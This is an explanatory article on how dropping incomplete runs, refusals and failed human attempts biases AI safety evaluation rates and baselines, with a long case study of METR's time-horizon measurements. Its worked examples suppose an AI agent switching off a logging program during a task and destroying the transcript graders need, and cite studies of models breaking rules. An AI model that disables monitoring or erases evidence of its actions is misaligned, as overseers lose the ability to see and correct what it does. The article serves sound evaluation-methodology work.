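# How filtering evaluation data for completeness changes AI safety baselines

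## How leaving out results changes a reported rate

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or tends to do, something harmful, such as explaining how to make a weapon or switching off a monitoring program that is blocking its task. The published result is usually a rate, such as "unsafe in 2% of runs", where a run is one attempt by a model or agent at one task. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely on the proportion of a yes-or-no outcome as their main or only measure.

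A proportion depends on its denominator, which is often smaller than the number of items or runs the testers started with. Runs crash, models refuse, graders disagree, and parsing software fails to find an answer in the required format. A completeness filter is a rule that keeps only items or runs with a usable label, output, score or ending. If the missing results are unrelated to safety, the filter only makes the reported rate less precise. Otherwise, it also biases the rate by an amount that depends on how many results are missing and how much they differ from the ones kept.

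### Where results drop out

Suppose a team tests whether an AI agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer, switches off a logging program while it repairs servers. The team may write 300 tasks and use only 100, because running all of them costs too much or because some have unclear instructions. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) describes papers on attacks against model safeguards that used as few as 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts from larger sets, in many cases with little or no record of how the researchers had picked them. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, could score SecBench on only 661 of the 47,910 questions its makers report, because they had released only 3,000 and just 661 of those were in English.

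For comparison, the team may also pay system administrators to do the same tasks. Some give up, some run out of time and some hand in work that fails the check. If the team averages only the successful attempts, the result can differ a good deal from the average for everyone who tried.

The harness is the software that runs the tasks, calls the model, scores the outputs and computes the reported number. It can lose runs to network faults, time limits or the agent's own commands. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute collected more than 600,000 samples of model behaviour in situations that gave the model a chance to break rules. About 6% of samples failed to complete.

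A completed run leaves a transcript, the record of instructions, model messages, tool calls and their results, and a parser tries to extract an answer from it. In one task that Berriche and colleagues audited, models had to match a software flaw to its root cause. The parser could read only 2 of the 1,000 answers from Google's Gemma-4, both of them correct. The benchmark's scoring rule leaves unreadable answers out of the denominator, so Gemma-4 scored 100.0%, compared with 0.2% over all 1,000 questions.

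Next, during grading, an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's outputs) may return no clear verdict, or human graders may disagree, and the team may then discard the item. Finally, whoever combines the scores may drop whole tasks or models. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, started with 4,576 models on a public leaderboard and dropped 181 because their results were incomplete. Combining scores also hides earlier choices about what to leave out. Accuracy over all questions and accuracy over readable answers are both percentages, and Berriche and colleagues point out that the distinction can be lost when a benchmark puts them side by side.

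If five stages each pass on 95% of the runs they receive, only about 77% of the runs reach scoring. If the team divides by the number of those runs alone, it is using a survivor denominator.

A reported rate means little without a baseline to compare it with. Evaluators use "baseline" for human performance on the same tasks, the rate of a reference model, the rate in a control condition (the same agent in a setting where it has no reason to touch the logs), or an earlier score of the same system. Filtering can change either the reported rate or the baseline. Dropping failed human attempts raises the human baseline, which makes the model look weaker by comparison. When the baseline is an earlier score, the unsafe rate may change without any change in the model if a laboratory repairs its harness between the two tests so that fewer runs crash.

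### Three kinds of missing data

Whether missing results distort a reported rate depends on why they are missing. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) shows when an analyst may ignore the process that caused data to go missing, and the usual classification of missing data goes back to it. *Missing data* (Carpenter and Smuk, 2021) gives the three kinds in their modern form. For a safety test, Y is the outcome of a run (1 if unsafe, 0 if not), and X is what the team knows about every run, finished or not, such as the task and its expected length.

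Results are missing completely at random if the chance of losing a run depends on neither X nor Y. The failures that Järviniemi and colleagues recorded come close to meeting this condition. Over 95% of the errors arose in outside infrastructure, for example while the harness was fetching the key that gives access to a model. They also came in bursts, when every new run failed for a short time. The team inferred that most failures happened before the model had produced any output, so the model's behavior could not have affected which of those runs were lost. The chance of losing a run did depend on the hour, but the hour is unrelated to the outcome, and Carpenter and Smuk include administrative causes of this sort under missing completely at random.

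Results are called "missing at random", rather misleadingly, if the chance of losing a run depends on X but, among runs with the same X, not on Y. Suppose the logging test has 500 short tasks and 500 long ones, and the agent acts unsafely in 10 of the short runs and 50 of the long ones. The full rate is 6.0%. Network faults then destroy 200 of the long runs, regardless of what the agent did in them. About 30 of the remaining 300 long runs are unsafe, so the rate among the kept runs is about 40 out of 800, or 5.0%. That is too low, but the separate rates for short and long tasks are still right, and an analyst who knows how many of each there were originally can recover the 6.0% by weighting the two rates by those numbers.

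Results are "missing not at random" if the chance of losing a run depends on its unseen result, even after accounting for everything observed. For example, an agent that switches off the logging program may also destroy the transcript the graders need. That run is missing because it was unsafe, and the surviving runs on similar tasks don't indicate that it was.

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), which runs simulations on incomplete benchmark data, lists safety refusals, in which the model declines to do the task, alongside network delays and rate limits as causes of data missing completely at random. It also lists items that trigger a model's safety mechanisms under data missing not at random. Only the second classification makes sense for a safety test, because a model refuses in response to what the prompt asks, which is closely tied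 to what the test is trying to measure.

Analysts can partly check this by testing whether the known features of a run predict whether its result is missing. Kearns ran a similar check before dropping the 181 models and found no relation to model size, publication date or overall performance. Finding no relation makes bias less likely but doesn't rule it out. Data missing at random and data missing not at random can look identical to the analyst, because the evidence that would distinguish them is missing. Carpenter and Smuk say that nobody can tell the two apart for certain from the data. The economist Charles Manski goes further in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), arguing that the assumption of data missing at random is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment, and that researchers adopt it mainly because it lets them report a single number.

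The terms for missing data are less settled than textbooks suggest. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that the term "missing completely at random" does not appear in Rubin's 1976 paper, and that later authors used "missing at random" for two different conditions. One concerns only the pattern of missing data that occurred, and the other, which is stricter, concerns every pattern that could have occurred.

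### How large the error is

Suppose the team keeps a share r of its runs. Let p_kept be the unsafe rate among the kept runs and p_dropped the unsafe rate among the dropped ones. The full rate p is the weighted average of the two:

p = r × p_kept + (1 − r) × p_dropped

Subtract both sides from p_kept. On the right, p_kept − r × p_kept is (1 − r) × p_kept, and so

p_kept − p = (1 − r)(p_kept − p_dropped)

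The error in a reported rate is the share of results dropped times the difference between the rate in the kept results and the rate in the dropped ones. If either is zero, the reported rate is correct. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for people who do not answer questionnaires. Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, use household spending on clothes to show how the error depends on both factors. Respondents spend $201 on average. If 5% of the sample does not respond, the error is $1.35 when nonrespondents average $228 and $15 when they average $501. If 40% does not respond, the errors are $10.80 and $120, and the last is 37% of the true mean.

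In the logging test, the team starts 1,000 runs and keeps 900, of which 18 are unsafe, so it reports a rate of 2.0%. Of the 100 dropped runs, 20 are unsafe, which is more than half of all the unsafe runs. The full rate is 38 out of 1,000, or 3.8%. The formula gives the difference as 0.1 × (0.02 − 0.20) = −0.018, so the reported rate is 1.8 percentage points too low.

A 90% completion rate would not have triggered a check for bias under some well-established rules. The US National Center for Education Statistics' *Nonresponse Bias Analysis* standard requires one when the response rate at any stage of a survey falls below 85%. That threshold may suit quantities that are common in the population, but unsafe acts are often rare. When the rate of unsafe acts among the kept runs is 2%, a small group of lost runs can easily contain as many unsafe acts as all the kept runs.

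In practice the team often does not know p_dropped, because nobody looked at the dropped runs or because no record of them remains. It can still calculate worst-case bounds, the lowest and highest rates the missing results could produce. If all 100 dropped runs were safe, the full rate is 18 out of 1,000, or 1.8%. If all 100 were unsafe, it is 118 out of 1,000, or 11.8%. The bounds are 10 percentage points apart, which is the share of runs dropped, and this holds for any yes-or-no outcome. The reported 2.0% is near the bottom of the range, as it always is for a rare outcome, because dropped runs can lower the rate only slightly but can raise it a lot.

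Ordinary error bars do not account for the error from leaving out results. The 95% confidence interval for 18 out of 900 is about 1.1% to 2.9%, which excludes the true rate of 3.8%. If the team ran ten times as many tasks and lost a tenth of the results in the same way, the interval would narrow to about 1.7% to 2.3%, and its upper end would be even further from the true rate. Manski distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows, from identification problems, such as outcomes missing for unknown reasons, which remain however large the sample gets.

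Such bounds have long been criticised as too wide to be useful. According to Manski, the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a conservative calculation of this kind for surveys in 1954, but Cochran played it down in 1977 because it gave such large values. Manski replies that researchers with wide bounds should accept that their data support only weak conclusions. How much the width matters depends on the case. Järviniemi and colleagues counted 132,669 instances of unsanctioned behaviour in 628,653 scored samples, or 21%. If the failed samples were 6% of everything the team started, the bounds on that overall rate run from about 20% to 26%, which is tolerable, and the evidence about why the samples failed suggests a figure near 21%.

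For Gemma-4 the bounds run from 0.2% to 100%, and the two published scoring methods give opposite ends of that range. When Berriche and colleagues reran the model with standard prompts and more lenient answer parsing, it scored 70.9%. Counting every unreadable answer as wrong was therefore also a guess about missing data, and it put the score far too low.

### Comparing systems after a filter

Most safety results are comparisons, and the error in a difference between two rates is the error in one minus the error in the other. The errors cancel only if the share of results dropped and the gap between kept and dropped results are the same on both sides, or if differences in the two happen to offset each other. Groves and Couper consider two groups whose respondents have rates of 50% and 30%. If nonrespondents in both groups have rates 20 points higher, and 5% of the first group and 50% of the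 second are missing, the true rates are 51% and 40%, so the true difference is 11 points rather than 20.

In AI evaluations, unequal loss is normal whenever the filter acts on something the model did. Two models may start with the same 1,000 tasks, which makes the comparison fair. But after the harness removes all crashed runs or refusals, each model has its own set of remaining tasks, which depends on how the model behaved.

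Leaving out unfinished runs can make two equally unsafe models appear to differ. Suppose models A and B each act unsafely in 100 of 1,000 runs. Half of A's unsafe acts crash the harness, because A tends to kill running programs, and none of B's do. Among finished runs, A has 50 unsafe out of 950, or 5.3%, while B has 10.0%. A looks about twice as safe because the runs it crashed were left out.

Leaving out refusals can also hide a difference between models. Suppose two models each get the same 1,000 prompts asking for dangerous instructions. Model C refuses 600 and gives usable instructions for 200 of the other 400. Model D refuses none and gives usable instructions for 500. With refusals left out, both models give usable instructions 50% of the time. Over all prompts, the rate is 20% for C and 50% for D. C is safer because it refuses more often, and the filter removes those refusals.

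Epidemiologists call this collider bias. A collider is a variable that two other variables both influence, and looking only at cases with one value of it can create a false link between those two or distort a real one. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) argue in *Collider scope* that selection into a study, or dropping out of one, can cause this bias, and that researchers too readily assume it affects only estimates of how common something is, not associations. In the example of A and B, the collider is whether a run finishes, which depends on which model is running and on whether that model acts unsafely. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes an old medical example, Berkson's bias, in which risk factors that are unrelated in the general population can appear negatively related among hospital patients, because either one can put a person in hospital.

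A comparison of odds can stay unbiased even when results are missing. Carpenter and Smuk show that this holds for comparisons between groups in logistic regression when the chance that a result is missing depends only on the outcome. Suppose two models have true unsafe rates of 10% and 5%, and half of each model's unsafe runs crash. The rates among the remaining runs are 5.3% and 2.6%, so the gap in percentage points has nearly halved, but the odds of an unsafe run are still 2.1 times as high for the first model as for the second. This no longer holds when the chance that a result is missing depends on the model as well as the outcome, as it did with A and B.

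Unequal loss affects some real rankings more than others. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, is missing 232 outputs, or 1.15%, all from three of its eighteen models. One of the three, GPT-5.6 Luna, lacks 77 of its 270 outputs in workplace chat, including every output for six of the 27 chat scenarios. Readers could not tell from the overall 1.15% how these gaps affect the ranking. When *SlopBench* rescored every model on only the scenarios that all eighteen had completed, seven models in the middle of the ranking changed places, each within its published margin of error, and the top and bottom stayed the same.

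### Which way the error points

The reported rate is too high if the dropped runs would have had a lower rate than the kept ones, and too low if they would have had a higher rate. The effect on apparent risk depends on what the rate measures, so the same filter can make risk look too high in one test and too low in another.

Dropping every run that crashed can raise or lower a reported rate, depending on why the runs crashed. In a test of whether an agent can break into a computer network, crashes may mostly come from agents mishandling their own tools. If 270 of 900 finished runs succeed, or 30%, and none of the 100 crashed runs would have succeeded, the rate across all 1,000 runs is 27%, so the filter makes the agent look more dangerous than it is. In the logging test, the same rule removed runs that had crashed because of an unsafe act, which made the agent look safer, with a reported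 rate of 2.0% instead of 3.8%.

| Figure | What the filter removes | Effect on the figure | The model looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate in a test of dangerous ability | Runs in which the agent failed | Too high | More dangerous |
| Rate of unsafe acts | Runs that an unsafe act cut short | Too low | Safer |
| Rate of unsafe acts | Runs in which the agent got stuck or refused and did no harm | Too high | More dangerous |
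| Human success rate, as a baseline | Failed human attempts | Too high | Less capable next to people |

A filtered rate may still be the right answer to a narrower question, such as how often an agent misbehaves when it is working properly. For that question, it is reasonable to exclude runs in which the agent was stuck. But it would be wrong to report the result as the rate over everything the agent attempted.

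### When leaving something out is legitimate

Clinical researchers have debated a similar problem for decades. *Post-randomisation exclusions* (Fergusson, Aaron and colleagues, 2002) explains that most agree the main analysis of a randomised trial should compare patients by the group they were assigned to. Exceptions are narrow. For example, the analysis plan for a trial of vitamin C, *Lessening Organ Dysfunction With Vitamin C (LOVIT) Trial*, lets the team exclude an ineligible patient after randomisation only if the information about ineligibility already existed at that point, the patient never received the assigned treatment, nobody broke the blinding, and two committee members who do not know the patient's group agree that the enrolment was a mistake. All four conditions help keep the patient's outcome from influencing the decision to exclude them.

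An AI evaluation can justifiably leave out an item if the item cannot measure the thing in question for any system and the team set the exclusion rule before seeing results. A question with a wrong answer key meets the first condition, as does a task that nobody could finish because its files are missing. A task on which one particular agent crashed does not, because other agents can finish it. The team needs to set the rule in advance because someone who dislikes a score can see defects in almost any item.

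The audit by Berriche and colleagues shows that model results can be a poor guide to which questions are faulty. The team flagged 1,140 questions on which a majority of models disagreed with the official answer, and had an automated verifier check 998 of them against outside sources. The verifier confirmed 238 as labelling errors and cleared 653. Deleting every flagged question would have removed nearly three sound questions for each faulty one. It would also have raised scores, because most models had been marked wrong on every flagged question.

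Some failures should be fixed and the test rerun, rather than dropped or counted. On another benchmark in the same audit, the harness allowed answers of at most five tokens (a token is a short piece of text), but the service that hosted OpenAI's GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The harness graded the error messages as answers, and letters in them matched correct answers by accident, which produced a score of 0.3%. The questions worked for other models, so there was no reason to exclude them. The audit team raised the limit and reran the test, and GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

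*Exclusion of enrolled participants in randomised controlled trials* (Rehman, Ferrand and colleagues, 2020) describes a workable way to handle borderline cases. In a trial of an antibiotic for young people with HIV and chronic lung disease, corrected height measurements showed that 11 of 347 participants had never met the entry limit for lung function. The investigators first wanted to withdraw them, but their oversight committees advised keeping them, partly because lung function varies with the time of day and the same people might have qualified on a second test. Before seeing outcomes by treatment group, the team decided to keep the 11 in the main analysis and planned a second analysis without them. The estimated effect of the drug on the lung-function score was 0.06 with them and 0.07 without, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero.

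## METR's human time baselines, built from successful attempts

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person, and METR bases this human baseline mainly on successful attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and called it the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate.

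The time horizon matters for safety because some of the outcomes that most worry researchers, such as an AI system developing a biological weapon or copying itself beyond human control, would require long sequences of work without help. Kwa and colleagues point out that many leading AI developers have also committed to choosing their safeguards according to measured capabilities. If the measured horizon is too short, a model looks less dangerous than it is, and developers may add safeguards too late. METR publishes its current figures in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and tends to prioritize models whose results will feed into an assessment of risks from autonomous AI.

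### From human times to a time horizon

The 2025 paper used about 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. SWAA, which METR wrote for the study, supplied 66 single-step tasks that take one to 30 seconds. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to achieve a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

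For HCAST, METR paid software engineers and specialists in machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks in the same computing environment as the AI agents. It rates each task by the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which for n times is the nth root of their product. For example, successes at 1, 2 and 4 hours give a rating of 2 hours. Kwa and colleagues preferred this to the ordinary average because a few human times are much longer than the rest, and because the geometric mean predicted model performance better. For RE-Bench, METR instead rates every task at eight hours and sets the passing mark at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

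Each model then attempts each task about eight times (a few runs failed because of infrastructure faults), and METR fits a curve to the results:

p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average β of roughly 0.6 on these tasks, with logarithms to base 2. With that slope, a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed on 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

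The prediction depends only on the ratio of h to t, so if every task were rated at half its true length, every model's estimated horizon would also be half its true value.

### The attempts METR left out

In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues report 286 successes in 454 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, so 168 attempts, or 37%, contributed no time to the baselines. The paper's other totals differ. Its description of HCAST gives 286 successes in approximately 460 attempts, and its main text gives 286 in 558 for HCAST and RE-Bench together, which would mean the filter removed 49% of attempts. The removed attempts include both ordinary failures and attempts that METR screened out for other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

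METR had no successful attempt to time for 21 HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated the lengths from the times for similar tasks and from trial runs that had not followed the strict timing rules. These tasks' ratings rest on judgement, but keeping them in the suite avoids one bias, because dropping every task that nobody finished would have removed some of the hardest ones.

On the short SWAA tasks, where METR's own staff set the times, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded. METR had written 71 tasks and removed the five that more than one person failed. With three or four attempts per task, two failures may mean that the question was badly written or only that it was hard. Removing these tasks probably has little effect on the main result, because SWAA serves mainly to place early models such as GPT-2. One of the paper's main authors explained in a later METR note that the trend is much the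 same whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds.

### Why METR used only successes

Kwa and colleagues had both a practical reason and a reason of principle for leaving out failed attempts. To use the failures properly, they would have needed enough attempts at each task to estimate how the chance of success rises with time spent, and human attempts are expensive. One of the team, replying to comments on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, put their cost at over $150,000.

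METR also wanted to exclude failures whose causes don't apply to AI models. Some contractors lacked the expertise for a task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or an interruption. The pay scheme made this worse. It offered bonuses for success and for finishing faster than other people, so a contractor making slow progress could often earn more by guessing or by giving up and starting another task.

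Leaving out a failed attempt is reasonable when the contractor has never used the relevant programming tools, because it reveals little about how long the task takes a suitable expert. But if someone gives up because the problem is hard, the rating needs to reflect that. Kwa and colleagues say a substantial fraction of failures seemed irrelevant to models, but they dropped all of them. They acknowledge that this makes task ratings too short and so understates what models can do. The bias is largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. They add that they may also be underestimating the pace of improvement.

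Kwa and colleagues also calculated a human time horizon that counts the failures. They scored each contractor's attempt as a success or a failure, as they would for a model, and got a horizon of about 1.5 hours. METR was paying the contractors for up to eight hours per task and would have expected a horizon of around eight hours. Kwa and colleagues regard the 1.5-hour figure as artificially low because of the pay scheme.

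Failed attempts can be short in other tests too. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 2,893 attempts by members of the public at game-like puzzle environments. The median successful attempt lasted 8.1 minutes and the median unsuccessful one 5.9. If most of the unsuccessful attempts had continued until time ran out, they would probably have lasted longer than the successful ones.

### A worked example of unfinished attempts

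Suppose six people attempt a task. Three succeed, after 1, 2 and 4 hours, and three stop without finishing, after 4, 8 and 8 hours. The successful times average 2.3 hours. METR uses the geometric mean, so it would rate the task at 2 hours, even though half of the group worked for at least four hours without solving it.

Statisticians call the three unfinished times censored, meaning the true time is unknown but longer than the observed one. Survival analysis is the set of methods for such data. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, because leaving them out would make the disease look deadlier than it is.

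The simplest survival model, the exponential, assumes that anyone still working has the same chance of finishing in the next minute, however long they have worked. If the rate of finishing is λ per hour, a person who finishes at time t contributes λe^(−λt) to the likelihood, and a person who stops unfinished at time t contributes e^(−λt), the probability of needing longer than t. The six people worked 27 hours in total and three finished, so the likelihood is λ³e^(−27λ). It is highest at λ = 3/27, which gives an average time of 27/3 = 9 hours, almost four times the average of the successes. The increase is smaller in the geometric mean, which METR uses. For an exponential distribution with an average of 9 hours, the geometric mean is about 5.1 hours, two and a half times the rating of 2.

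Three successes give a very imprecise estimate, with an approximate 95% interval of 3 to 28 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically has about four attempts per task, so METR's practical objection has some force. A model that pooled information across tasks would be less erratic than six separate times, but it would need assumptions about how tasks resemble one another.

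There is a deeper difficulty with the 9 hours. The model assumes that people who stop would have needed, on average, as much extra time as anyone else who was still working at that point. In this example that means 9 more hours each. Other assumptions about the three who stopped give very different averages:

| Treatment of the three unfinished attempts | Average time for the task |
|---|---|
| Left out | 2.3 hours |
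| Would have finished at the moment they stopped | 4.5 hours |
| Needed 1 more hour each | 5.0 hours |
| Needed 9 more hours each (exponential model) | 9.0 hours |
| Needed 20 more hours each | 14.5 hours |

The lower worst-case bound is 4.5 hours, and there is no upper bound because some of the three might never have finished. So if all six people are suitable for the task, the success-only average is too low, whatever the three would have done next.

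A fixed eight-hour limit fits the exponential model well enough because it stops everyone at the same point, however close they are to finishing, but a pay scheme that rewards giving up does not fit it. Contractors who can see that they are nowhere near an answer have the most to gain from leaving at four hours. They would have needed more extra time than the people who carried on, so 9 hours would be too short. But contractors who left out of boredom when they were nearly done would make it too long, as would contractors who lacked the right expertise, if the rating is supposed to describe a qualified person. The recorded times alone cannot show which group is larger, so these results are missing not at random. METR could have learned more by asking each person why they stopped and how much longer they expected to need, although the answers would have been rough.

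In the later METR note, one of the paper's main authors accepts that survival analysis would increase the measured task lengths, because it treats a failed attempt of X hours as evidence that the task takes more than X hours.

### Correcting for the human success rate

Successful attempts can take the same time on two tasks of very different difficulty. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes two hypothetical tasks, one that takes people 1 to 10 hours and another that takes 1 to 100, with all times in each range equally likely. With an eight-hour limit, the successful times on both tasks are spread evenly between 1 and 8 hours and average 4.5. The tasks differ in how many people succeed, with 78% succeeding on the first and 7% on the second.

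METR later adopted a correction that uses this information. For its comparison of time horizons across domains, it defined a task's length as the total human time spent if people drawn at random attempt the task one after another until somebody succeeds. Let s be the success rate, and let m_success and m_fail be the average lengths of successful and failed attempts. On average there are (1 − s)/s failures before the first success, so

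expected time = m_success + ((1 − s)/s) × m_fail

If failed attempts last as long as successful ones, this simplifies to the average time divided by s. METR used this version for OSWorld, a test of operating a computer through its screen. People succeeded on 72.36% of OSWorld tasks, so METR multiplied every human time by 1/0.7236, an increase of 38%. It also adjusted the times for two sets of mathematics problems.

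In the six-person example, the full formula gives 2.3 + 6.7 = 9 hours. This matches the exponential estimate because both methods divide the total hours worked by the number of successes. The shortcut gives 4.7 hours because the failed attempts in the example lasted much longer than the successful ones. For the contributor's two tasks, the full formula gives about 7 and 110 hours, which clearly separates them. These figures are higher than the true averages of 5.5 and 50.5 hours because the formula measures the total time spent when a new person starts over every eight hours. On hard tasks, that is more time than one person would need to work straight through.

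METR did not apply the correction to its own software tasks, again because many of the human failures had causes that don't affect models, and it noted that this may make software horizons too short relative to other domains. The correction would lengthen the ratings by a factor of roughly 1.6 based on 286 successes in 454 attempts, or 2.0 based on 558 attempts. The factor would be larger on long tasks, where people succeeded less often, and smaller if METR could first remove the irrelevant failures. Even a factor of two would not change METR's main comparison between domains, in which horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning.

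### Comparing models with people's own success rates

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes another use for the failures. It keeps METR's ratings but compares each model's success rate with the contractors' at every task length, and finds the length where the two curves cross. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours but was more reliable than the contractors on tasks up to about 4.5 hours. Across the models analyzed, the crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon.

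Part of that speed comes from the arithmetic. If a model has horizon h_M and slope β_M, and people have horizon h_H and slope β_H, the curves cross at the length t* where

log t* = (β_M × log h_M − β_H × log h_H) / (β_M − β_H)

The human curve is flatter because people's success rate falls more slowly with task length. As a model's slope approaches the human slope, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point t* grows without limit, even if the model has improved only a little. Small errors in the human slope can therefore change t* a lot. METR's pay scheme probably distorted that slope, since people have more reason to abandon long tasks than short ones.

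The contractors' fitted success rate on 16-hour tasks was 22%. Raising it to a hypothetical 80% moved the projected date at which models would outperform people on tasks of every length from September 2026 to April 2027. So counting every failure as a true limit of human ability can make models look stronger than they are, while leaving the failures out can cause the opposite error.

Zhao (2026) cautions in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the flat human curve does not by itself show that people become less likely to fail the further they get into a task. Researchers often describe such curves with the Weibull formula, in which success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)^κ), with s setting the time scale. If κ is 1, each extra minute of task length carries the same risk of failure, and if κ is below 1, the risk per minute falls as tasks get longer. Zhao cites Gus Hamilton's estimates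 of κ, which are about 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models. Zhao proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve as a risk that falls during each task. People who quit hard tasks early and persist with promising ones could plausibly flatten the curve as well.

### Effect on the trend

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A constant error in the ratings would not change that rate and would shift the dates only slightly. In one of their projections, halving all horizons delayed the arrival of AI with a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delayed it by 4.8 years.

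The bias from dropping failures grows with task length. Suppose a task's true length is its rating, in minutes, raised to the power 1 + g. Each doubling of the measured horizon is then 1 + g doublings of the true one. If ratings are right for one-minute tasks but half the true length for tasks rated at eight hours, g is about 0.11, and a measured doubling time of 7 months becomes 6.3 months. This agrees with the later METR note, which argues that even an error related to task length would make little difference to the long-run trend, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. The note is less confident about the apparent acceleration in 2025. Most of the longer tasks had no human times, so a systematic error in the estimates could distort it.

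The HCAST contributor reran the analysis without the estimated tasks and got almost the same trend. One suggested explanation was that models in early 2025 failed nearly all of those tasks, so the exact ratings hardly mattered. That explanation stops applying as models improve, which the contributor warned about at the time.

A factor of two in the horizon can matter a great deal when judging a particular model, and METR's margins of error are already about that wide or wider. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates these intervals by resampling groups of tasks, single tasks and the models' attempts, so they do not cover the error from discarding failed human attempts.

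### Longer tasks and fewer measured times

METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks (157 from HCAST, 66 from SWAA and 5 from RE-Bench). Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalysed its data in October 2026, report that 29% of the tasks use an expert's estimate because METR could not get measured human times or judged them invalid, for example when too few people succeeded. In the 2025 paper, 21 of 169 tasks (12%) used one. If SWAA and RE-Bench still need no estimates, roughly 42% of HCAST tasks now rely on an expert's estimate, up from 22%.

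Estimates have their own biases, and some may be too high. The HCAST contributor's task never had a successful timed attempt, so METR's main evidence was the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both of them earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor says they reported honestly but found the incentive worrying. The contributor also noticed that METR's data listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

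Random error can also make the longest tasks look longer than they are. In a March 2026 analysis, METR compared repeated attempts at the same tasks and found that 80% of single human times were within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. The tasks recorded as longest are therefore likely to include many overestimates, which inflate the horizons of the strongest models. One correction for this noise cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, although METR stresses that the size of the reduction is very uncertain. Capping all task lengths at eight hours lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

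These findings weaken the claim that METR's horizons must be too short, because noise in the ratings and dropped failures bias the horizons of the strongest models in opposite directions. They do not show which effect is larger. Correcting for noise does not remove the effect of dropped failures, because the "true" length in the noise analysis is an average of successful times. METR lists accounting for people who fail to complete tasks as a reasonable change it had not yet made.

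The problem has become harder to fix because the suite can no longer reliably measure the most capable models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Replacing the estimates would mean paying several skilled people to work for days on each of many tasks, and more of them are likely to give up on longer tasks.

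### METR's trials of developer productivity

METR has met a related problem in its randomised trials of how much AI speeds up programmers, where the baseline is the time developers take without AI. The results help show how much AI is accelerating AI research. Developers list tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decides whether AI is allowed for each task. In the first trial, which used data from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

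The second trial began in August 2025 with 10 developers from the first trial and 47 new ones, and covered more than 800 tasks. By then many developers did not want to work without AI, and some declined to take part. In surveys, 30% to 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

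METR (2026) published the results in February. Among the returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the new developers, they took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect. METR calls the estimates a likely lower bound on the true speed-up, because the missing developers and tasks are the ones people expected AI to help most.

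Random assignment does not solve this, because the filtering happens before METR assigns any tasks. The comparison is fair for the tasks that developers submitted, but we can infer little from it about the ones they held back. Suppose developers withhold a quarter of their tasks, and AI would cut the time for those by 50% but cuts the time for submitted tasks by only 4%. The average reduction across all tasks would then be 15.5%. The real share of withheld tasks is unknown, because METR's 30% to 50% figure is the share of developers who withheld at least some tasks. METR thinks the selection affects a minority of developers and a minority of tasks, which limits the bias.

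"Lower bound" here is a judgement about the direction of the error, unlike a worst-case bound, which follows from arithmetic. This judgement depends on developers being roughly right about which tasks AI speeds up. That is plausible, but METR warns that developers' reports of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable, as it documented in the first trial.

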